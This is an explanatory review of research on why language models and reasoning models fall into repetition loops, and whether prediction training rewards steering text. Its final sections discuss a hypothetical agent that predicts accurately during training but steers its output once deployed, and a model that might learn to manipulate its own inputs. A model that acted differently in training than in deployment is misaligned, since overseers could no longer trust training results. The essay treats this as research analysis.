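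Disabling induction heads altogether to reduce repetition would have a serious drawback, because models also use them to learn from examples in a prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied this trade-off by switching off repetition neurons and induction heads, separately and together. According to *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, that study reduced repetition while preserving learning from examples by taking account of how deep in the network the neurons were.

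### Do all loops run on the same parts?

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting the same loop from Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. For natural loops, they gave it the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and used greedy decoding, which led to repetition 82% of the time. For prompted loops, they gave it each of the repeated phrases written twice, with no other text.

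The model produced identical loops with different internal activity. In natural loops its confidence was high from the first copy, while in prompted loops it began low and rose sharply. Nearly all the attention heads pushed the model to continue a natural loop to some extent. In prompted loops most heads had little effect, and some increasingly pushed the model to leave the loop. Under top-p sampling, prompted loops tended to keep repeating the same phrase, while the repeated text in natural loops changed more.

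Two heads contributed strongly in both conditions, but in natural loops their contribution rose sharply only at the second repetition. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts in some other way, and that the copying mechanism starts to contribute once the text contains two copies. This matches the distinction Lee and colleagues drew between entering a loop and staying in it.

The evidence is only suggestive, because Mahaut and Franzon estimated which token each head favoured but didn't switch any heads off. They also kept only the natural prompts that led to a loop, which may explain some of the difference in confidence. In the smallest model they tested, with 70 million parameters, the two conditions looked more alike.

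Deliberate attacks may cause repetition through another mechanism. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) found that when attackers drive a model into runaway repetition, the distinctive changes appear in layers 0 to 3, rather than between layers 9 and 18 as in harmless repetition. This difference held in three models. Suppressing the whole output of attention in the early layers worked better than suppressing single heads, which again counts against one small circuit causing every loop.

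### Editing neurons

If a few components drive a loop, changing them permanently should prevent it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tried this on four of Google's Gemma 4 models. In one failure, the smallest model, E2B, was asked to list the 88 constellations and gave 47 mostly correct entries, then "Volans" for the remaining 41.

To find neurons to edit, the researchers captured a looping output and disabled the network's layers one at a time to see which affected the repeated token most. They then estimated how much each neuron in those layers contributed to the token, and tested the top candidates by editing the weights and generating complete answers.

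In E2B, reversing the effect of one neuron removed all 13 loops from 128 outputs. But the researchers had chosen the edit using those same prompts and random seeds. On 96 new outputs, the edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4, fixing five and creating three. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

The edits they finally selected did better on new outputs, although the size of the edit and its success varied widely.

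| Model | Parts edited | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| 26B | 3 expert modules | 9 | 6 |

The 26B result could be due to chance, and random edits of the same size did about as well as the chosen edit. In E4B, the chosen edit beat all five random edits. Every loop in this test came from reworded versions of the original prompts, so the edits may not help with other tasks. E2B's lists also became less complete.

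The search for neurons was unreliable. When the researchers repeated it on six other looping outputs from each model, the most important layer was never the one they had originally selected. When they switched off E2B's three strongest candidate neurons, four loops remained, in which the model got stuck on different constellations, so other neurons can evidently sustain looping too. In longer outputs, the two larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead of looping exactly, as the 31B model had with a repetition penalty.

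These results show that a loop can depend on a few neurons in a particular model and task, but they don't identify a general repetition circuit.

### Removing the copies from memory

*LoopGuard* changes which earlier tokens the network can attend to, without changing its weights. During generation, a model stores numbers for each earlier token in a key-value cache so that attention doesn't have to recompute them. The paper reports that in a loop, some attention heads concentrate on the most recent, repeated stretch of text. Each new copy adds nearly identical entries to the cache, which keeps attention on that text.

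LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it removes the repeated stretch from the cache but keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some recent tokens.

The tests used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of outputs looped almost to the 2,500-token limit, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. Pruning throughout, instead of waiting for signs of a loop, still left 79.8% looping. Accuracy on a question-answering test didn't fall.

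Because the weights and the decoding rule stayed the same, the experiment shows that these loops depended on the earlier copies staying visible. It is weaker evidence that concentrated attention is the cause, since removing the copies would help whatever kind of feedback caused the loops. LoopGuard had to step in about five times per output on average, so the models apparently tended to start repeating again after each pruning. One set of prompts encouraged this by asking the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat.

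### Same training text, different networks

Li and colleagues changed the data and kept the type of network the same. The fixed-point census did roughly the reverse by comparing existing models trained on the same text. It ran each of 17 models from 96 pairs of random tokens, repeatedly adding the most likely next token and dropping the oldest. It counted how many runs ended on a fixed point, a token that leads to itself, such as a newline that is always followed by another newline.

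Seven of the models compared had trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text, and came in two closely matched sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Runs ending on a fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 45.8% |
| RWKV | 430 million | 1.0% |
| Mamba | 370 million | 1.0% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5.2% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% |

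RWKV and Mamba process text differently from Pythia, but that can't explain the split, because GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia. The contrast also held at other sizes. Pythia's rate was between 37% and 80% in models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo's never exceeded 5.2% in models with up to 2.7 billion.

In every Pythia model and the two larger GPT-Neo models, the newline was the most common final token. Pythia then produced another newline, while GPT-Neo almost always produced a different token. The census suggests that the training text determines which token the runs reach, and something about the network determines whether they keep repeating it.

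The study is observational, so it can't overturn Li and colleagues' experiments. Even with the text and size held fixed, model families differ in many other ways, including how they divide text into tokens, the order of the training data and the training settings. The models also received no prompt, and adding nine tokens of context changed the result substantially. Widening the window from two tokens to 16 eliminated fixed points in four of six models.

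A more basic reason not to read the table as a ranking of how much models loop is that every model loops under this procedure. A fixed rule that sees only two tokens has a finite number of pairs to visit, so it must eventually return to an earlier pair and then repeat forever. RWKV, Mamba and GPT-Neo do this too, but through cycles of more than one token. The census measures only whether a model gets stuck on a single token, which is a narrow form of repetition.

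One comparison varied the training data instead. A second version of Pythia-410M was trained on a copy of The Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, and its repetition rate was almost the same as the original's, at 42.7%. But the reduced collection was smaller, so the second model was trained on much of it twice, which put some repetition back.

### Two steps in one process

The data and network accounts mostly describe different stages. Training text contains recurring names and phrases, and a network that learns to copy them predicts the text better. Attention heads and neurons do this copying, and they respond the same way when the repeated text is the model's own output. The census paper cites research connecting the two stages, which found that how often word pairs repeat in the training text governs whether induction heads form.

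The accounts conflict only if one of them is taken as the whole explanation. Li and colleagues call repetition in the data the fundamental factor, yet human text almost never loops, and their models' output was over ten times as repetitive as the training data. Greedy decoding probably causes much of that increase, since pure sampling removed nearly all of GPT-2 Large's loops. A copying circuit can explain why a model repeats more after training on more repetitive text only if the text affects how strongly the circuit acts.

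Both accounts can explain repetition without assuming that the model has a goal. Copying reduces errors on ordinary documents, so training strengthens it. An induction head makes a token more likely if it followed the current token earlier in the text, regardless of how predictable the later text will be. Finding such a mechanism doesn't rule out a preference for predictable text, since that would also have to operate through neurons and attention heads. The preference would require a component whose effect on the next token depended on how easy the following text would be to predict. None of these studies reports one, but they weren't designed to find it.

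## Why do reasoning models loop, and what does temperature fix?

Copying circuits can keep a loop going, but they don't explain why reasoning models often start repeating themselves halfway through a mathematics problem. Developers train these models to write out long working before they answer, usually with worked examples first and then with rewards for correct answers. The working normally includes checks, false starts and returns to earlier steps, so the models learn to revisit what they have already written.

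Many small reasoning models come from distillation. Developers train a small model, the student, to predict the reasoning and answers that a larger model, the teacher, wrote for many problems. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), a student can pick up its teacher's long and unnecessary reasoning this way. But students can loop far more than their teachers do, so inheritance alone doesn't fully explain their loops.

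### Which models loop, and on which problems?

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) at least 20 times.

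The strict criterion avoids counting harmless repetition as looping. Counting runs of 10 that appeared only 10 times raised the looping rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra responses inspected were harmless, such as solutions that kept reusing a long mathematical expression.

All nine models looped at temperature 0, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. The table gives the looping rates at temperature 0 for two groups of models. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher of the first three models, and QwQ-32B was the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models.

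| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Within each group, larger models looped less. Other factors matter too, since one of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models looped two and a half times as often as the other.

Most models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the hardest third with the easiest third at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% at the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

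A student model that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher under the same decoder. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. The comparison of OpenThinker3 with QwQ-32B supports this well but doesn't show what the errors are.

The evidence on size is less consistent. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models, counting a loop whenever a model returned to a step it had already found to be wrong. But *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation. Its Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all looped in 27% to 31% of responses, although the R1-distilled Qwen models looped less with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. Duan and colleagues chose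 problems that provoke loops, including very long calculations, so their results may apply less to ordinary mathematics. Where larger models do loop less, the trend is the opposite of what we would expect if looping were a goal that more capable models pursue better.

### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning could cause loops. They call the first "risk aversion", though it results from arithmetic rather than any caution on the model's part.

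Suppose that at some point in its reasoning, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restarts 30% of the time. The restart is easy to learn because it looks the same in every problem, but the right step varies, and the student can't distinguish it from four steps that would be right in other problems.

Let r be the probability the student gives to restarting and s the probability it gives to each of the five steps. Since the student can't distinguish the five, and each is right equally often, its best choice is to treat them alike. Its average training loss is then

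−0.3 ln r − 0.7 ln s, where r + 5s = 1

The loss is lowest when r = 0.3 and s = 0.7/5 = 0.14, which gives 1.74. If the student restarted less, with r = 0.1 and s = 0.18, the loss would rise to 1.89. Training therefore pushes the student towards 0.3 and 0.14.

Greedy decoding now picks the restart, because 0.3 is more than 0.14. When the student returns to the same point, the probabilities are the same, so it restarts again. With a restart probability of 0.3, confusing three steps is enough to cause this loop, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23.

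The student gives restarting a probability of 30%, which exactly matches how often the teacher restarts. Its error is that it spreads the other 70% over five steps, when a better student would put it all on one.

The table shows how temperature changes these numbers. The last column is the average number of times the model would have to choose at this point before it took the right step, assuming the probabilities were the same each time it returned.

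| Model and temperature | Restart | Right step | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 0 | 100% | 0% | never succeeds |
| Student, 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 50 |
| Student, 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 9.6 |
| Student, 1 | 30% | 14% | 7.1 |
| Perfect learner, 1 | 30% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Perfect learner, 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Raising the temperature to 1 stops the student from restarting endlessly, but it still needs about five times as many choices as a perfect learner. A higher temperature can't close this gap. The five steps are equally likely, and raising the temperature only brings the probabilities of all six options closer together, so the right step never has more than a one-in-six chance. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

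### Testing the idea on a small maze

The calculation assumes that the student has no access to its earlier restarts, but a transformer can attend to them. Pipis and colleagues tested whether real networks loop in this way by training small ones, mostly with about 85 million parameters, to navigate a simple graph.

A start point leads to a centre, and five separate paths lead from the centre to five end points, one of which is the goal. The network reads a shuffled list of the links, with random labels, and writes a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each move goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard choice is at the centre, where the network must choose the path that ends at the goal, because everywhere else only one link leads onward.

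With greedy decoding, the trained network reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while guessing a path would have succeeded 20% of the time. Many walks went back and forth between the start and the centre until they ran out of space. Shortening the paths made the choice at the centre easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

The loops returned when the network was smaller. On a version of the short-path task, a 12-layer network never looped under greedy decoding, while a two-layer network returned from the centre to the start about 10 times per walk and a one-layer network about 53 times. The two smaller networks also assigned too much probability to the restart, an error that the simple calculation leaves out. So a hard problem and a small network can produce the same kind of loop, which fits the AIME results.

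In another version, the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path before restarting, so the network could learn to explore. At temperature 1, this network reached the goal 72% of the time, while its teacher almost always did. The network's walks averaged 67.4 moves, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

### Making the same mistake again

The second mechanism does not require a hard step. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each walk chose a path at random at the centre, followed it to the end and restarted if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each of the five paths a probability of 0.2.

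The trained network came close to this, but its small errors persisted, so a path it slightly favoured on one visit to the centre tended to be favoured on the next. While a path keeps its lead, greedy decoding chooses it every time, even if the lead is only 0.21 to 0.20. The network reached the goal in only 44% of tests, and it took its most-visited path about 12 times per walk.

The network's top choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Copying its earlier choice could explain part of this. But its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so there was no earlier choice to copy.

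Temperature works much better against these small errors. The network reached the goal about 99% of the time at every temperature tested above zero. At temperature 1, its walks were about as long as the teacher's (29.6 vs. 29.9 moves). Whether temperature is a real fix or a stopgap therefore depends on how large the errors are.

Changing the training walks also worked. When each path that the walk had already tried became 0.1 less likely, the network stopped revisiting paths under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

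These figures come from an October 2026 revision. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected networks after Taehyun Kim pointed out an error in how the original experiments handled padding, the filler added to make training examples the same length. Some details changed, but the main conclusions did not.

### Signs of both mechanisms in real reasoning

OpenThinker3-1.5B showed something like risk aversion on a 2025 AIME problem. The letters A to L are paired at random to make six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept restating that each word is two letters in order and never got further.

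Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher continue it. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at two temperatures and used GPT-5 to check whether each contained a useful insight.

| Temperature | Student, of 50 | Teacher, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 34 |
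| 1 | 8 | 32 |

The extra randomness helped the student, but left it far behind.

In another problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the student reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake that had led to it. At temperature 1, 21 of its 50 continuations resolved the contradiction correctly, compared with 48 of the teacher's. This resembles the second mechanism, but the gap between the models suggests that the correct fix was also hard for the student to learn. Both examples come from one small model, so they illustrate the mechanisms but don't show how common those mechanisms are.

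Later in the same solution, the student got stuck listing sums of three digits. When the teacher continued from that point with greedy decoding, it looped too. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. It let student models repeat themselves for 200 tokens, then gave the text to a Qwen3-8B teacher, which continued the loop in 93% of cases with greedy decoding. A good teacher may therefore rarely loop only because it rarely starts a loop, as nostalgebraist predicted of larger models.

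The maze experiments suggest one source of this difficulty in stopping. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that kept looping between the start and the centre. The network's probability of restarting then climbed towards 1 as the loop went on, whereas without these walks it stayed about the same however often the network restarted. This result also fits nostalgebraist's account.

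Raising the temperature has the same mixed effect in a real model as in the maze. It removed most of OpenThinker3's loops. Chen and Wang showed that truncation traps a model in a loop more easily at low temperatures, which may partly explain this. But the students' responses were still substantially longer than the teacher's. This is consistent with the risk-aversion account, though a weaker model might need more steps for other reasons.

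### Ideas repeat before words do

In the student's letter puzzle, the reasoning repeated itself for several paragraphs before its wording became fixed. Duan and colleagues studied this pattern with 700 problems of seven kinds, including square roots, long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

Loops of digits were about as common in ordinary models as in reasoning models, while loops of statements mostly affected reasoning models. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into statement loops in 45% of its responses and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in less than 1%. Digit loops occurred in 17% and 19% of their responses, respectively. Some digit loops persisted even at temperature 1. A calculation that correctly produces a long run of zeros already looks like a loop, so another zero is a reasonable prediction.

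Duan and colleagues tracked the ideas in a statement loop by averaging the network's internal state over each sentence and sorting the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the reasoning began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied, and the text repeated exactly only later.

They think these loops start when the model can't find a solution but keeps trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before a loop, and the model gave them more attention than in responses that didn't loop. However, being stuck could cause both the hesitant words and the loop, so the comparison doesn't show that the words themselves contribute to looping.

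This order of events also explains why a remedy aimed at repeated wording can leave the underlying problem in place. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, for example, the larger Gemma models kept correcting themselves after the neuron edits.

Duan and colleagues used the early signs to build a warning system that monitors the network's internal state after each sentence. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording repeated, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead. But it also flagged 24% to 34% of responses that never looped, and these would be cut short needlessly if every warning ended the response.

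### Does the model know that it is repeating itself?

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also detected repetition from a network's internal state, and concluded that reasoning models are "self-aware" when they are trapped in it.

One study split each model's reasoning at its blank lines and used a second model to compare the pieces. A piece counted as repetition if it was almost identical to an earlier one (a similarity of at least 0.99). When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered a set of hard science questions, 73% of the pieces were repetition at temperature 0 and 25% at temperature 0.6.

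They then found the point in each of 1,000 reasoning texts where repetition took over, labelled every piece after it as stuck, and trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the network's internal state at each blank line. A linear classifier multiplies each number in that state by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. On new problems, the classifier was right about 90% to 94% of the time at temperature 0, and 78% to 94% of the time at 0.6.

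When the classifier flags two pieces in a row, the system cuts off the text and prompts the model to finish its answer. At temperature 0, this shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to the science questions from an average of 12,974 tokens to 6,027, but accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. Some responses began looping again after the cut.

The result shows that the network's state contains information about whether the text has become repetitive, which is unsurprising because the state depends on the text. Duan and colleagues found that the internal states for the same word became almost identical from one round of a loop to the next, which would make a loop easy for an outside classifier to recognise. But the researchers supplied the labels and trained the classifier, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information to judge its own reasoning.

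Other experiments show that some of this internal activity does affect the output. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified features whose activation rose sharply during endless repetition and which, like those Yao and colleagues found, helped cause it. The same features were active when repetition was appropriate. They seem to represent and promote repetition in general, and nothing in the result suggests that they mark it as a mistake.

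A model that noticed the repetition and changed course because of it would be better evidence of knowledge. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested a related ability by inserting irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning. The models tended to continue from those thoughts, and the researchers judged this to be far from a general awareness of their own thinking. A model can also describe the problem correctly without escaping it. While trying to recall the title of a television episode, Gemma 4 31B wrote "I am looping" and announced a new attempt, in a response that used thousands of tokens on that one title.

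### Retraining the token that starts the loop

Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and other devices, has reduced loops by further training. It uses "doom loops" to mean word-for-word repetition, whereas the Gemma study uses the term for endless rephrasing.

*LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes Liquid AI's first fix for looping, which had several stages. Training on example reasoning lowered the loop rate only from 15.74% to 14.98%. The company then generated six responses to each prompt and trained the model to favour the best one over a looping one, which reduced the rate to 4.32%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition brought it down to 0.36%.

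A later method, Antidoom, changes much less of the model. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, sets out the steps:

1. Generate responses to hard problems at a low temperature, and collect those in which a passage repeats at least four times.
2. Find the first token of the first repeat.
3. Take up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that position.
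4. Train the model to favour those alternatives over the token that began the loop, while holding its other scores nearly constant.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" started 11.4% of the loops and "Wait" started 2.6%, so hesitant words were not the main triggers. The model's developer evens out how often each token appears in the training data, because suppressing common words too strongly damages the model's reasoning.

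Antidoom cut the loop rate of LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4%, and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Both models also scored better on tests, which Liquid AI says is because they now reach answers they could already produce. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models with up to 375 billion parameters, adopts the same training method.

Before the repair, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. After the repair, both models did best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse as the temperature approached 1. The usual advice to run reasoning models at a fairly high temperature may therefore work more because it reduces looping than because it helps models explore different solutions.

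Antidoom doesn't teach a model the hard step. In the earlier example, lowering the restart's probability from 0.30 to less than 0.14 would make greedy decoding choose one of the five steps, but the right one would still be no more probable than the other four. The higher test scores suggest that the models often had a good alternative available. Liquid AI also found that one round of training could expose new loops that began with other tokens, and that training for too long created more of them.

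Pipis and colleagues would rather make the hard step easier to learn. They suggest finding the places in a teacher model's reasoning where the student model predicts badly and adding short hints there before training, but they leave this for future work.

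## Does prediction training reward making text predictable?

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text accurately, but not for steering towards predictable text, because the next token always comes from the data, whatever the network predicted.

Suppose a document continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", but the network gives most of its probability to "your". Its loss on that token is high, and it then predicts the next token from the text that includes "all". "Your" never enters the text, so training can't reward the network for what would have followed it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blind training, because the model's outputs don't affect the data that training later scores it on.

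### A shift that costs something and gains nothing

Suppose that, at some point in the training documents, the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The token after A is harder to predict, with an entropy of 3 bits, compared with 0.5 bits for the token after B. The table compares a network that predicts A and B accurately with one that gives B more than 40% because the text after B is easier to predict. Both networks assign the correct probabilities to the token that follows A or B.

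| | Accurate: A 60%, B 40% | Leaning: A 40%, B 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss on this token | 0.971 bits | 1.088 bits |
| Average training loss on the next token | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Expected entropy of the next token in free generation | 2.0 bits | 1.5 bits |

The loss on this token is −0.6 log₂ p(A) − 0.4 log₂ p(B), and the lean raises it by 0.117 bits. The loss on the next token is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.0 bits for both networks, because the documents still continue with A 60% of the time. The lean therefore raises the total training loss on the two tokens by 0.117 bits.

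In free generation, the decoder draws A or B from the network's own probabilities and adds it to the text. The lean now cuts the expected entropy of the next token to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 bits. But pretraining never generates text this way, so this half-bit reduction can't influence the parameters.

Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B raises the average loss by only about 0.0003 bits. Training therefore does little to correct an error of that size, and a network with limited capacity or training could easily have one. But moving one point from B to A raises the loss by about the same amount, so training doesn't favor errors that make text more predictable.

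### Thinking ahead, preparing and steering

A network can take later text into account without steering it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three abilities that people often confuse: thinking ahead, preparing for later predictions, and steering the text.

Pretraining directly rewards thinking ahead when it improves the next prediction. For example, working out how the opponent might reply helps a model predict a strong chess player's move.

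Preparing means doing calculations now that later predictions will need. A transformer's attention lets later positions use the internal results from earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier calculations to improve later predictions too. The essay's example is that a network starts retrieving facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as it reads the name, though the next word is probably just "is". If capacity is limited, the network may devote less of it to the next token, predicting that token slightly less accurately in exchange for predicting later ones better. But this doesn't favour tokens that would make later text easier to predict.

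Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much preparation matters. They trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small so that later predictions could not influence earlier calculations. Its loss was 3.40, compared with 3.28 for ordinary training (perplexities of about 30 and 27). A network that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. Most of what later predictions used was therefore a by-product of predicting the next token. Preparation mattered more in larger models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters.

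Steering means choosing a token because of its effect on the text that follows. Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on the essay, offered a toy model that shows why training can reward preparation without rewarding steering. It has three parts:

- f reads an input x and produces a representation of it;
- g₁ uses the representation to predict a first output, z₁;
- g₂ uses the representation and the true z₁ to predict a second output, z₂.

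Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. Predicting 0 more often would not help g₁, because g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data. But both predictions use f, so if f is small, training may reduce accuracy on z₁ somewhat to improve accuracy on z₂.

Training also doesn't reward g₁ for hiding useful information in its output. Suppose z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89, which g₂ is too small to calculate. If g₁ wrote 55.0000000000034, the last digits would give g₂ the ninth number, 34, which it could add to 55 to get 89. But during training g₂ reads the true value of z₁, not g₁'s output. The extra digits only make g₁'s answer less accurate, so training removes them.

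Oesterheld points out that the conclusion about f depends on using the true z₁. If training gave g₂ the output of g₁ instead, f could lower the total loss by getting g₁ to do calculations that g₂ needs.

### Why pretraining leaves loops alone

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies language models, points out that pretraining doesn't teach a network to avoid loops, for the same reason that it doesn't reward them. Even if a prediction would lead to a loop when the decoder acted on it, the loop never happens during training, so it can't raise the loss.

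Welleck and colleagues' sequence-level training taught a model to avoid repetition by penalising it in the text the model generated. The model's own output therefore affected its training, which does not happen in pretraining.

Janus adds that training incentives don't determine a model's goals. Training selects parameters that predict well, but a model with such parameters could still have goals about the effects of its outputs, including making later text easier to predict. Janus knew of no convincing argument for expecting that particular goal to develop.

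Steven Byrnes suggested one way a model might come to make text predictable in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. A system that searches for every pattern that helps prediction might learn that its own outputs affect the data it sees next. If someone then connected it to an interactive environment, it might use this knowledge to choose its outputs, even though training never rewarded that. The commenter interstice replied that training discourages any habit that makes the current prediction worse, however sophisticated the reasoning behind it. That is a good answer for behaviour that appears during training, but training would not correct a habit that appeared only afterwards.

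A model that isn't trying to make its text predictable can still seem to be doing so. If it predicts a writer who sticks to safe, familiar phrases, it will use such phrases too, which makes its text predictable.

### Could prediction favour an internal search?

In 2020, John Maxwell argued online that pretraining might teach GPT models to search through possible continuations internally. His example was a poem about cheese in which the first two lines end in "white" and "night" and the third begins "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but few words rhyme with it. A poet who noticed this might write "marigold" instead, so a network that looked ahead for rhymes could predict the poem better. Maxwell worried that a network might also use this kind of search to make plans in situations its developers hadn't expected.

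The search he had in mind was beam search, which would favour predictable text. In the earlier example, suppose A has eight equally likely successors, while B has two, with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11. These give the entropies of 3 and 0.5 bits. The most probable continuation has a probability of 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 through A and 0.4 × 0.89 ≈ 0.36 through B. A network that relied too heavily on an internal beam search would therefore overestimate the probability of B. Pretraining would correct this, because A still occurs in 60% of the documents, and would keep the search only where it made predictions more accurate.

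One reply was that a perfect predictor gains nothing by looking ahead. Its probabilities for the next token already reflect every possible future, so averaging over those futures would give the same probabilities. Maxwell answered that real networks aren't perfect, and that looking ahead might help them improve.

Nostalgebraist doubted that looking ahead would help much, comparing text to weather, where forecasts built on earlier forecasts soon become little better than guesses. Even "orange" might be right, because the writer could be illustrating Maxwell's point about rhyme. Another participant thought that models look ahead all the time, since choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the following word. This participant expected them to do it by representing where a sentence is heading, not by running a beam search.

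Later experiments support that participant's claim about "a" and "an", at least for larger models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The smallest models always produced "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The larger model's internal activity represented "accountant" before it produced the article. Switching off that activity made "an" less likely, so the model was using it.

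The evidence that models plan rhymes is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned the rest of the line around it. They cite earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku did both, choosing "rabbit" and then writing a line that led up to it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the previous line in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information stored there. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, including some with as few as 1 billion parameters.

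A model that builds a line around "rabbit" is directing text towards a chosen word, but poets do this too, so training a model to predict poetry rewards it. The model would be steering towards predictability only if it gave a word more probability than poets' choices justify, and did so because that word would make the rest of the line easier to predict. These studies don't test whether models do this.

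*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues of how people might use predictors safely, lists an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy as one thing a language model might turn out to be. Such an agent might make a poor prediction now to make later ones easier, which is very close to the predictability goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce agents with long-term goals of their own. Predicting the data is a simple goal, so a network gains less by learning a different goal that merely leads it to predict well. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward caring about the long term, so developing that concern would take an additional step.

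They are less confident about what happens after pretraining. A network that predicts people well needs some ability to represent long-term planning. Later training, especially reinforcement learning, could lead the network to use that ability in its own choices.

A long-run agent could also predict accurately during training and steer only when generating text. In the A and B example, it would avoid the 0.117-bit penalty, so a low training loss can't rule out such an agent. The agent would have to tell its own output apart from the training documents, which might be possible because generated text tends to drift away from ordinary text. Ruling it out would take experiments on what the model does when its choices affect the text.

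### When a model's own text enters training

The A and B argument assumes that the network can't influence its training data. If developers instead trained the network on text sampled from its own probabilities, training would no longer penalize a lean towards B. A network that gave B a 60% probability would be trained on text in which B appeared 60% of the time, so its prediction would be accurate.

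Even then, the usual loss wouldn't push the network towards B, because any set of probabilities already fits its own samples on average. There would be a push only if training also rewarded the choice between A and B according to how predictable the next token was. The reward for B would then be 2.5 bits higher than for A. During this kind of training, developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original probabilities. In this example, the penalty for leaning towards B would again be 0.117 bits, before any weighting.

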